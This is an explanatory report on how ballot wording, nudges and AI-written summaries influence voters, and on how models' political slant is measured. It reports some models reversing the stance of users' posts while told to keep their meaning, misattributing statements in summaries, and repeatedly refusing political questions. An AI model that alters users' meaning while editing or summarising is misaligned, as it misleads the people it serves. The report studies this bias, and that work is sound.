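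This complicates the case for plain language but does not defeat it. The original legalese also affects votes, probably in favour of no votes and abstentions, so keeping it is not neutral. Plain wording is an improvement when it moves people's votes towards opinions they already hold. The concern is about voters who have no opinion and will read only the explanation. If a chatbot turns 90 words of bond law into two friendly sentences, some of these voters may support the bond because the sentences were pleasant to read. Adding the main objection in equally simple words would be a sensible precaution, though none of these studies tested it.

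The effect is probably small for any one measure. *Direct Democracy*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the same research group used eye movements in another study to predict votes on ballot measures. The group called the effects modest but noted that measures can win by a very narrow margin. Campaigners are still interested in wording. Supporters of an Idaho reproductive-rights initiative hired Hillary Shulman to assess the state's official titles for a court case, according to *Declaration of Dr. Hillary C. Shulman*.

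### What voters already know

Wording influences voters most when they have little other information. Shulman and colleagues cite a survey experiment by the political scientists Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan, who showed about 6,100 Americans differently worded summaries of measures on same-sex marriage and public funding for abortion. The wording changed how people voted, but much less among those who also saw endorsements from well-known interest groups. In a smaller follow-up, Burnett and Kogan put a link to the full text of each measure below the summary, and only 6 percent of participants clicked on it. Endorsements are quick to read, so they may protect more voters from the influence of wording than access to the official text does.

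Before the 2010 election, courts ordered changes to the ballot language of two California propositions, but Fresno County mistakenly printed the old versions. In *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*, Binder, Childers and Johnson (2015) compared the county's votes with those in the rest of the state. They conclude that wording affected the result for Proposition 22, a little-noticed measure on how the state and local governments share tax revenue. Proposition 23, which would have overturned California's global-warming law, was the subject of a vigorous campaign, and there they found no statistically significant effect. Fresno differs from other counties in more than its ballots, so this comparison isolates the effect of wording less well than a randomised experiment would. Unlike a laboratory study, though, it uses real votes cast after a real campaign.

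Many measures are closer to Proposition 22 than to Proposition 23 in how much attention they get. Shulman and colleagues found that 30.5 percent of the 167 statewide measures in 2018 had no campaign spending and did not concern a moral or social issue. They expect the share to be much higher among local bonds and sales taxes. Many people don't notice even well-publicised measures. Researchers who interviewed more than 1,500 Arkansas adults shortly before the 2014 and 2016 elections estimated that only about one in four voters was aware of even one measure on the coming ballot, according to The Journalist's Resource. An explanation could therefore have an unusually large influence on how people vote on a proposal like the county sales tax.

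A chatbot that tries to stay out of politics might make this worse by leaving out who supports and opposes the tax, the information that did most to weaken the effect of wording in Burnett and Kogan's experiment. In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins found that people who could recall an endorsement for or against California's Proposition 7 voted much like people who could recall certain basic facts about it. An endorsement can substitute for some knowledge of a measure, at least for voters who know what the endorsing group wants.

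Arguments against a measure also seem to sway voters more than arguments for it. In a telephone survey of 956 Massachusetts voters and a national survey of 1,000 adults, Joshua Dyck and Shanna Pearson-Merkowitz added a short argument for or against to questions on six ballot issues. According to The Journalist's Resource, opposing arguments lowered support by about 9 to 24 points. On second-trimester abortion, an opposing argument made people 9.8 percent more likely to vote no, while a supporting one raised the yes vote by less than 1 percent. Even an explanation that gives one benefit and one drawback may therefore leave readers more inclined to vote no.

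Across political subjects generally, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled many framing experiments and put their verdict in the title.

### Nudges before and after correction

Research on nudges is useful here mainly as a warning about effect sizes. A nudge changes people's behaviour through how their options are presented, without banning any of them or changing incentives much. Examples are making organ donation the default, sending a reminder about a dental appointment and putting fruit at eye level. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea, and several governments set up "nudge units" to apply it.

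In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and reported that nudges had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. The philosopher Dung (2025) notes in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* that an intervention of that strength would raise average IQ by about six and a half points. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. If ten teams test a useless nudge and only the team with a lucky result publishes, anyone who reviews the published work will conclude that the nudge works. Results from small studies vary more by chance, so a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. When the smallest studies report the largest effects, that may be a sign of selective publication.

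In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data by combining several statistical models. Some estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, and others estimate how effects shrink as studies become more precise.

| Kind of nudge | Example | Average effect as published | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
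| Information | Displaying how much energy an appliance uses | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Structure | Enrolling people unless they opt out | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Assistance | Sending a reminder | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| All nudges | | 0.43 | 0.04 |

Information nudges are the type closest to a written explanation, and Maier and colleagues found strong evidence that they have no effect on average. For nudges as a whole, the evidence was inconclusive. Using only the most precise estimate from each study gave an average of 0.11 instead of 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They emphasise that effects vary widely between studies, so some nudges may work very well even if most do nothing. On the blog Data Colada, behavioural scientists criticise averaging the effects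 at all, arguing that an average over 447 effects of very different interventions describes none of them.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided the guesswork of correcting for missing studies by obtaining all 126 trials that two of the largest American nudge units had run, covering 23 million people. In academic journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials. They attribute about 70 percent of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. The academic trials had 484 participants on average, and the government trials about 10,000.

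Nobody has assembled a comparable record of unpublished ballot experiments. Most of the wording studies above involved hundreds of people, and a finding that two titles produced the same vote would have been harder to publish. Their gaps of 11, 12 and 27 points are therefore probably larger than the effect of wording on a typical ballot.

Explanations could also have larger effects than the nudge figures suggest. Most nudges try to get people to do something they would otherwise put off, such as seeing a dentist or saving money, and a better sentence in a letter may not be enough to make them act. A voter in the booth has already made the effort to vote, and choosing yes takes no longer than choosing no. Defaults, the strongest nudges, have no real equivalent in a text. They work on people who do nothing, but a voter who does nothing about a ballot measure does not vote on it.

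### The dispute over framing by information

Knowing that framing effects are small does not settle whether officials may choose a frame because it works. Sunstein defends nudging mainly by arguing that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a form has to list one option first, so it makes no sense to object to influence as such. Hastings and Cann likewise concede that no ballot title is truly without a frame, and hope only for a reasonable one with little effect on voters.

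A county must use some frame, but that does not entitle it to use whichever frame wins. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein propose a limit that they take from the philosopher John Rawls, usually called the publicity principle. A government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens. The county's press office could easily defend "keeps the sales tax at its current rate", because the sentence is true and today's rate is a natural comparison. It could defend "raises next year's sales tax" just as well, so the principle does not help it choose between two honest sentences. The principle is more useful for judging how an office made its choice. For example, few officials would want to announce that they had tried both sentences on focus groups and printed the one that produced more yes votes.

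A willingness to defend nudging would not satisfy its critics. Two of the objections Dung collects apply most directly to explanations of laws: that nudges are hard to see, which puts them beyond democratic control, and that they influence decisions without engaging people's reasons. Voters can dispute the claim that the roads need repair much more easily than they can dispute the word "keeps", because most readers will not notice that anyone chose it. Another objection comes from medical ethics, where informed consent requires telling patients the whole truth about a treatment, not just the favourable parts.

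Telling readers that someone chose the wording may do little to protect them. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people are about as susceptible to a nudge when they know about it as when they do not. If so, officials would lose little by being open, which strengthens the case for disclosure. The review also reports that nudges work better when people already want the option. This makes the charge of manipulation less serious for a reminder to see a dentist, but not for wording that influences undecided voters.

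Dung adds that weak nudges are not automatically harmless. If hidden influence is wrong because citizens cannot see or control it, it is still wrong when it moves only one voter in a hundred. Its benefits shrink along with its effect, so a public health campaign has less to weigh against the moral objection. For a ballot measure, the benefit was already doubtful. The usual defence of a nudge is that it helps people get something good for them, but residents disagree about whether the sales tax is good for them, and the election is supposed to settle that question.

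A cafeteria can put only one dish in the best spot on the shelf, but a county or a chatbot can give both comparisons in one sentence: "The sales tax is 8.5 percent today, would stay there if the measure passes, and would fall to 8 percent if it fails." So the fact that some framing is unavoidable doesn't justify giving only one comparison. Emphasis is harder to fix, because even a longer answer has to put something first, and many readers would stop before the end.

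## What language models keep, drop and stress when they summarise

Suppose 20 residents speak at a public hearing on the county sales tax and a chatbot summarises the transcript. The chatbot has to choose which comments to include, put them in order, reword them and attribute them to someone. Each step can favour one side without producing a false sentence.

If ten residents spoke for the tax and ten against, a summary could cover six supporters and two opponents and report all eight correctly. It could begin with potholes and mention the cost to poor households only in its last line. It could also change how strongly people seem to feel, for example by describing a bus driver who was furious about the tax as a resident who "raised concerns about affordability".

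The way a summary attributes claims is easier to overlook. For example, the sentence "The tax will repair 40 miles of road, but opponents say it takes a larger share of poor households' income" presents the benefit as a fact and the drawback as an opinion, even though the benefit is a forecast and anyone can check the drawback against spending figures.

A model can tilt a text by adding a true detail. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares two accounts of Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signing a law against most abortions in 2019. Wikipedia reports the signing neutrally. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model, begins its sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". A classifier put the probability that the writer supports conservatives at almost 0 for Wikipedia's sentence and almost 1 for Grokipedia's. These figures measure the classifier's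 confidence, not the strength of the slant, but a short, accurate description was apparently enough to change its answer.

### Whose speeches reach the summary

The most thorough test of selection and attribution is *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025), which used five models to summarise 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a small version of Google's Gemma 3. The debates date from 2005 and 2006 because the researchers wanted to summarise each one from both the original languages and English, and the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations.

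The researchers were looking for *inclusion bias*, the systematic omission of some speakers, groups or positions, and *hallucination bias*, the systematic misrepresentation of what they said. The usual measures of summary quality detect both poorly, as the researchers show with an invented debate about office spending. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks that would waste money, and Ringo would prefer pastries.

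| Summary of the debate | Score for the whole text | Average score by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Both columns use BERTScore, the measure that scored simplified insurance clauses too highly in the Quebec study. It compares the meanings of the words in two texts. A summary that swaps John and Paul keeps nearly all the same words, so it gets a higher whole-text score than an accurate paraphrase.

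For the second column, the researchers scored each speaker separately. They gave another model, Alibaba's Qwen3, only the summary and a speaker's name, and had it reconstruct that person's issues, position, arguments and proposals. Then they compared the reconstruction with the original speech. If a summary omits Ringo, Qwen3 has nothing to reconstruct and he scores zero. Three people checked reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96 percent of them accurate. On this measure, the accurate paraphrase scores higher than both faulty summaries, but only narrowly, so rewording still lowers the score. The measure is better for comparing groups of speakers than for judging a single summary.

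A speech's position in the debate made a large difference to its score. In the study's regression, the opening speech has a predicted score of 0.46 in a summary by Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 0.17 for a speech halfway through and 0.22 for the last one. GPT-5 was much more even, at 0.50, 0.42 and 0.40. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the last speakers and often left out the middle of a debate entirely. A human summariser might also give more space to opening speakers, who often introduce the proposal, but that would not explain why Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the end.

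The researchers then told the models to give equal attention to all speakers. This did not significantly reduce the speaking-order loss in any of the five models, and GPT-5's scores fell overall. Changing the procedure helped. The model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings, such as position and proposal. It then combined these summaries heading by heading before writing the final summary. For Claude Sonnet 4, the predicted scores became 0.38 at the start, 0.26 in the middle and 0.28 at the end, a gain for speakers in the middle and a loss for the first speakers. A deployer could try the same procedure on a bill, section by section, though Cunningham and colleagues did not try this.

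Summaries of speeches in less common languages also scored worse, though the gap was smaller. The researchers ranked languages by their number of Wikipedia articles, a rough guide to how much text in each language the models had trained on. The gap appeared even when the model worked from the official English translation, so the model's command of the language cannot be the whole explanation. The translators often worked through a third language and may have lost details. The scoring software may also be worse at comparing an English summary with a speech in a less common language. Structured steps did not remove the gap.

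Finally, the Claude models covered left-of-centre parties more fully than others. Phi-4 did too, but this became visible only after structured steps had reduced the number of speakers it left out. The parties' treatment differed mainly in how much of each speech the summaries included, and much less in how accurately they reported it. The comparison adjusts for when people spoke, but not for how specific their speeches were. If left-of-centre members made more concrete proposals in these debates, even a fair summariser would have included more of what they said.

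### How often a summary adds a frame

Cunningham and colleagues measured what summaries leave out, while Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured how often they steer readers towards an interpretation. Their benchmark counts a summary as framed if it presents an article through an identifiable interpretive lens, for instance by selective emphasis, evaluative wording or assigning responsibility, and as not framed if it conveys the core event without one. Since every summary selects something, the benchmark measures whether the framing is strong enough for a trained reader to notice.

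One of their examples comes from a BBC story. The human summary reported a study's finding that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A language model wrote instead about "a growing scandal over the sale of meat products that contain animals". The model left out the study and the donkey meat, and its use of "scandal" makes the story sound shocking.

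The benchmark covers 15,499 summaries from 27 systems. Three OpenAI models labelled each summary, and the majority decided. Experts then labelled 320 of the summaries themselves. They agreed with 77.8 percent of the jury's "framed" labels, but also found framing in 16.3 percent of the summaries that the jury had passed as not framed. Pastorino and Moosavi use these two figures to correct the jury's count:

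framing rate = (0.778 × summaries labelled framed + 0.163 × summaries labelled not framed) ÷ all summaries

If the jury labels 60 of 100 summaries as framed, the formula gives a rate of (0.778 × 60 + 0.163 × 40) ÷ 100, or 53 percent. The rate for human summaries was about the same for political news and 31 percent for health and science. Because the formula only gives rates between 16.3 and 77.8 percent, it makes systems look more alike than the jury's raw count does.

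Nearly all of the most capable systems, such as GPT-4 and Claude, framed political news more often than people did, and many also did so with health and science news. Systems with additional training on BBC summaries framed less often than the same systems without it, probably by 8 to 19 percentage points. A developer that wanted plainer explanations of laws could presumably train a model on examples of them.

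These rates are a weak guide to current chatbots. Some of the 27 systems, such as GPT-2, were old even when the benchmark appeared, and developers have since replaced GPT-4 and the Claude 3 models. The human-written BBC summaries used for comparison are only one sentence each, which leaves unusually little room for framing. Texts that the jury labelled as framed averaged 147 words and the others 83, so a system that writes more has more chances to frame. The experts checked only machine-written summaries, so nobody knows how often the jury misjudged the human ones.

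In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, then checked whether each summary kept its source's positive, neutral or negative tone. The tone changed in 21.86 percent of cases, though complete reversals were rare. When GPT-3.5-turbo summarised interviews, 13.1 percent of its summaries went from positive or negative to neutral, and 11.5 percent went from neutral to positive or negative, mostly negative. Its summaries of reviews lost praise more often than they gained it. About 6 percent of all summaries resembled the beginning of the source noticeably more than its middle. All four models are small or old, and tone is only a small part of framing.

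### What happens to a draft

Officials may also write an explanation themselves and ask a model to polish it. They might expect this to be safer than asking for a summary, because the model starts with their wording. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany tested a similar task on social media posts. They gave nine models short texts by people arguing either side of 13 contested topics, and used the system prompt to tell the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. Depending on the prompt, the models had to turn an argument into a post, or to improve a post, polish it or make it more engaging.

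Classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after a model rewrote it. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, turned 18.8 percent of posts against feminism into posts in favour of it, and 0.9 percent of posts in favour into posts against. For Google's older Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 60.8 and 0.4 percent. On the death penalty, the models shifted texts towards opposition. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed 11.2 percent of the arguments for it and 1.6 percent of the arguments against. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), a university statement, reports that models from different companies tended to lean the same way, for example towards gun control and legal marijuana.

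Some of these reversals are mistakes by the classifiers, which agreed with human labels on about 82 percent of the posts about feminism. Others come from misread sarcasm. One user mocked alarm about cracking ice and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, but a model rewrote this as a sincere post ending in "#ClimateAction". The percentages would probably be much lower for official drafts such as county leaflets, which contain little sarcasm and would not prompt quite the same requests for more engaging text. But telling the models to preserve the meaning was no more reliable here than asking for equal attention was in the parliamentary study. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) likewise reports that models made changes throughout a text when people asked them only to edit it.

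Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined a feature closer to an AI explanation, the "Explain this post" button on the social network X. They gave Grok, xAI's model, X's published instructions and 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and collected 1,170 statements. For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of the statements supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the statements were supportive and 4 percent opposed the post. The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they removed the guideline asking for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", which does not mention abortion.

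### When summaries become calmer

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, July 2026) seems to contradict much of this. The researchers tested the summary buttons in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser, collecting 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, evenly divided between left, centre and right. This audit is the best evidence on what ordinary users see, because it used the browsers' own buttons instead of prompts written for a model.

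In the audit, 28 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary. About 95 percent of neutral articles received a neutral summary, and more than half of the articles that expressed anger received a calmer one. GPT-5.2 rated the texts and matched a human on ideological slant only 80 percent of the time, so some articles that seemed to lose their slant may never have had any. But random errors would move about as many articles away from neutral as towards it, whereas an average of about 1,650 articles per browser received a less slanted summary and about 440 neutral ones received a slanted summary.

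Still, about seven in ten slanted articles kept their slant. Edge toned down 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally. All three browsers toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them, by 41 to 23 percent on average. For Democrats the two figures were almost the same. Xia and colleagues suspect this is because journalists express these opinions differently. Even so, someone who reads only the summaries would miss more of the praise for Republicans than of the criticism.

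On average, the source article supported 83 percent of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent. The rest contained something the article did not confirm, often because of loose wording or added background. In a sample of 880 sentences, 163 were wrong or impossible to confirm, and about 51 of those credited somebody with the wrong statement or action. Typically, two people had said different things and the summary attributed both statements to both people. In a summary of the county hearing, the same mistake could make an opponent of the tax appear to endorse the road repairs.

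Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) found an even stronger pull towards the middle, which they call centre-collapse. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, they had nine models summarise 1,000 articles in four ways: faithfully, from the centre, from the left and from the right. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, then labelled every summary left, centre or right. The table gives the percentage of summaries whose label matched the request or, for faithful summaries, the label of the original article.

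| Model | Faithful | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.6 | 84.5 | 97.4 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5 | 43.1 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5 | 64.4 | 95.2 | 52.7 |
| Grok 4 | 44.2 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 83.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.8 | 11.8 | 89.4 | 6.8 |

Most of the mismatches were summaries that Gemini labelled centre. The models also had more trouble writing from a right-wing perspective than from a left-wing one. Kennedy and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that safety training makes models prefer cautious language and that Grok 4 does better at partisan summaries because xAI tries harder to avoid refusals.

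The low scores for faithful summaries may be due in large part to the judge, Gemini. When the researchers had the models label 12,000 original articles, the best model matched the existing labels only 48 percent of the time. Gemini, like the other commercial models, labelled too many of those articles centrist, and it could have done the same with the summaries. The existing labels are also rough, since a right-leaning newspaper prints plenty of ordinary news. The results for left and right summaries are harder to dismiss, because Gemini recognised most of Grok's as partisan.

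*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026), a third study, tested 13 open models on combining several articles about the same event, from left, centre and right outlets, into one summary. The summaries gave too little space to centrist material and too much to partisan material. Medium-sized models were often fairer than the largest ones, and prompts asking for fairness helped only some models. Unlike the parliamentary study, this one found no significant effect from the order of the texts, perhaps because the articles on each event totalled fewer than 5,000 words.

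### How both results can hold

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The browser audit rated the tone and slant of a whole summary, while the parliamentary study measured how much of each person's speech the summary kept. A summary can describe everyone in the same mild tone and still leave out more of what one side said. Huang and colleagues also gave their models partisan and centrist articles together, so the models had to choose between them, which a browser summarising a single article does not have to do.

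The starting text matters too. The BBC summaries were already plain, so a model could add drama much more easily than remove it. Many of the articles in the browser audit were partisan or angry, so a model had a lot to tone down. Both results would follow if models move any text towards their usual style, and that style is livelier than a BBC summary but calmer than a partisan article. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same models both kinds of text.

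Tsirtsis and colleagues use a formula for this kind of pull when they model how edited posts spread through a social network:

new opinion = *m* × old opinion + (1 − *m*) × *ν*

Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), *m* is the share of the original opinion that survives, and *ν* (the Greek letter nu) is the position that the model treats as neutral. Suppose that *m* is 0.8 and *ν* is 0.6, slightly in favour of the county tax. A supporter's text at 0.9 becomes 0.84, and an opponent's at 0.1 becomes 0.2. Both become more moderate, but the opponent's text moves further, and a balanced text at 0.5 would move to 0.52. So a model can reduce the slant in partisan texts while adding a slight slant to balanced ones.

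The formula is a simplification, since some of the rewritten posts became more extreme. It also doesn't explain where a model's neutral point comes from. The researchers found only a moderate correlation (0.41) between the opinions that models stated when asked directly and the direction in which they shifted other people's posts. On atheism, models shifted posts in the opposite direction to their stated opinions. Models' answers to political questionnaires are therefore an unreliable guide to how they will edit or summarise.

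The framing rates, the browser audit, centre-collapse and the study of combined articles all come from news, and none of these experiments used a law, a ballot measure or a public plan. A statute is already neutral in tone, like a BBC summary, with no anger to remove or journalist's opinion to tone down, so added framing is probably the greater danger. The loss of material from the middle seems more likely to carry over, because laws are long and their exceptions can be anywhere. But when a chatbot answers from news stories and campaign pages instead of the measure itself, it may treat them much as the browsers treated news articles.

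### Whether the centre is neutral

Calmer summaries have advantages. Xia and colleagues point out that partisan news increases hostility between the parties, and that negative reporting drives many people away from politics altogether. Someone who wouldn't finish an angry article about the sales tax might read a calm four-sentence summary of it.

However, tone carries information. Journalists use it to convey how urgent or serious something is, and it lets readers see where the journalist stands. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the measure using a page by the campaign against it. If the chatbot removes the exclamation marks but keeps the campaign's choice of facts, readers get one side's case in a voice that sounds impartial, and they may be less sceptical of it than they would have been of the original.

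The centre also depends on which positions are at the ends. The labels in these studies come from American politics, and a position in the middle there may be well to one side in another country. Within one country, the middle can move whenever a party changes its position. A model that always aims for the middle would then explain a law differently even though the law had not changed.

An explanation of an official text is better judged by whether it matches what the text does than by its political distance. An accurate account of a drastic proposal will sound drastic. If a measure would abolish the county's bus service, a chatbot could truthfully write that it "changes how the county provides transport". That wording is moderate, but a passenger who relied on it would not know that the buses would stop.

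## Whether models lean politically, and how that is measured

If a model pulls every text towards the same middle position, it matters where that position is. Most researchers who have looked for political *slant*, a consistent tilt towards one side, report that language models lean left of centre. But they measure slant in very different ways, and a model that looks left-wing on one test can look centrist or conservative on another.

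### Quizzes and opinion surveys

The quickest method is to give the model a quiz written for people. The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Users agree or strongly agree, or disagree or strongly disagree, with each one, and there is no neutral option. The website weights and adds up the answers, then places the user on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

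Jochen Hartmann and colleagues published an early test of a model's political leanings in January 2023. The answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, placed it among left-wing libertarians. Other researchers got similar results. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues counted 12 studies that had given models the Political Compass test by February 2024, all of which tested a version of GPT-3.5.

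Opinion surveys let researchers compare models with real population groups. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put survey questions to nine models and compared the spread of each model's answers with that of Americans' answers. If 60 percent of Americans and 80 percent of graduates favour a policy, for example, a model that gives "favour" a probability of 0.8 is closer to the graduates than to the country as a whole. The models trained with human feedback were closer to the views of liberal and higher-income people.

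Röttger and Hofmann's team objected that quizzes force models to take sides. Earlier researchers had usually instructed models to choose an option. When the team gave ten models the Political Compass without insisting on a choice, four never picked an option, and even the most compliant model didn't pick one for about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 answers that didn't pick an option, 63 gave arguments for both sides. If a model takes a side only when forced to, its choice is weak evidence of what it would tell a voter.

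Small changes in the question also changed the results. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, its position on the compass moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across ten such rewordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions. When the researchers asked for a blog post or an opinion piece instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions. Most of the changes on economic questions were towards the right.

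Still, every rewording of the multiple-choice test left GPT-3.5 in the same left-libertarian quadrant. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that the choice of model explained over 90 percent of the variation in scores and the phrasing under 2 percent. A quiz may therefore rank models fairly well without showing how far any of them leans in ordinary use. It also cannot place a model that refuses to answer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reported that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so repeatedly on two quizzes given to seven chatbots.

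### Voting advice and writing tasks

Voting-advice questionnaires cover policies more than principles. Before many European elections, voters can answer a few dozen questions on a website and see which parties or candidates they agree with most. Researchers can enter a model's answers instead. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that a Danish team did this with statements from 2022 and 2026, and concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice. The team gave the models no background information, but a chatbot helping a voter will often search the web first.

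A slant may also appear when people ask chatbots to write something, even if nobody asks for an opinion. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined 3,916 writing requests from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 issues. Another model classified each resulting text as for, against or neutral. On 111 issues, at least half of the texts by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, shared the same positive or negative stance. Some of these stances are welcome, such as opposition to domestic violence. But on 20 issues where the researchers could compare the models with American voters, all eight models tested were much closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

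Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, adapted this method for Sweden's 2026 election. Six models wrote Swedish texts about 107 proposals, and a classifier scored each text from −2 (only against) to +2 (only in favour). The researchers then measured how far a model was from each party:

distance = average over all issues of |model's position − party's position|

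Grok's texts on introducing a third legal gender averaged −0.46, which is closer to the conservative Moderates (at −2, a distance of 1.54) than to the Green Party (at +2, a distance of 2.46). Over the 97 issues with known party positions, all six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant.

However, the "neutral" Swedish prompts could be one-sided. For the proposal "Sweden should adopt the euro", the neutral prompt could ask for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. That may be why no model wrote mostly negative texts on any proposal. The researchers had also not finished checking the classifier against human judgments.

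### Ratings by readers of both parties

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured slant by asking readers to judge it rather than by calculating it. They put 30 contentious questions to 24 models and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. The readers compared answers side by side and made 180,126 evaluations, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

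*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats considered nearly all the models' answers left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. Readers rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least. One answer they rated as left-leaning, from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, argued that abolishing the death penalty promotes fairness and did not mention victims' families or deterrence.

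When the researchers told models to be neutral, readers found the answers less slanted and trusted them more. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* adds that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest for quality. People evidently want more from a chatbot than agreement, at least when they are rating answers for a survey.

The Washington Post tried a simpler test in 2026, sorting six models' answers by whether they gave left-wing arguments, right-wing arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-wing arguments 80 percent of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93 percent of the time. But the newspaper had limited answers to 30 words. A critic objects in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* that hardly any users set such a limit,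 and that ChatGPT usually presents both sides when it can answer at greater length.

The objection weakens the headline figure, but the test may still be useful for studying very short explanations. A voter who asks for one sentence on the county sales tax sets a similar limit, and a model with room for only one consideration has to choose which one to include.

### How models voted in 48 Swiss referendums

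None of these methods shows how a model responds to a real proposal. Swiss citizens vote in federal referendums four times a year, and the government sends them a booklet explaining each proposal. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, used those booklets to check whether models vote the way their questionnaire answers suggest.

For the questionnaire, Barmettler put the 75 questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice site, to 72 models and kept the 66 that gave usable answers. One question asks whether Switzerland should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The prompts were in German and included arguments for and against. After dropping eight questions about dividing up a budget, Barmettler compared the other 67 answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament. "Yes" counted as 100, "rather yes" as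 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0:

agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's answer − party's answer)² ÷ 100²)

Suppose a model answers "rather yes" to two questions and a party answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other. The squared differences are 625 and 5,625, which average 3,125, so the agreement is 68.75.

Nine leading models voted on 48 proposals from March 2021 to March 2026, including a climate law and a ban on face coverings. They received the official texts in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers, each at three levels of detail: the summary, the summary with background, and the full text with both sides' arguments. The models could answer only yes or no. This produced 5,094 responses instead of the planned 5,184 because some texts lacked the necessary chapter. Agreement with a party was the percentage of votes in which the model's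 vote matched the party's official recommendation.

Barmettler's main results come from the German summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of those questions, which left eight models. On Smartvote, their answers generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. In the referendums, the answers of five of the eight agreed most with the Centre, a party in the middle of the Swiss spectrum. The models' agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 points higher than with the Centre on Smartvote, but 22 points lower in the referendums.

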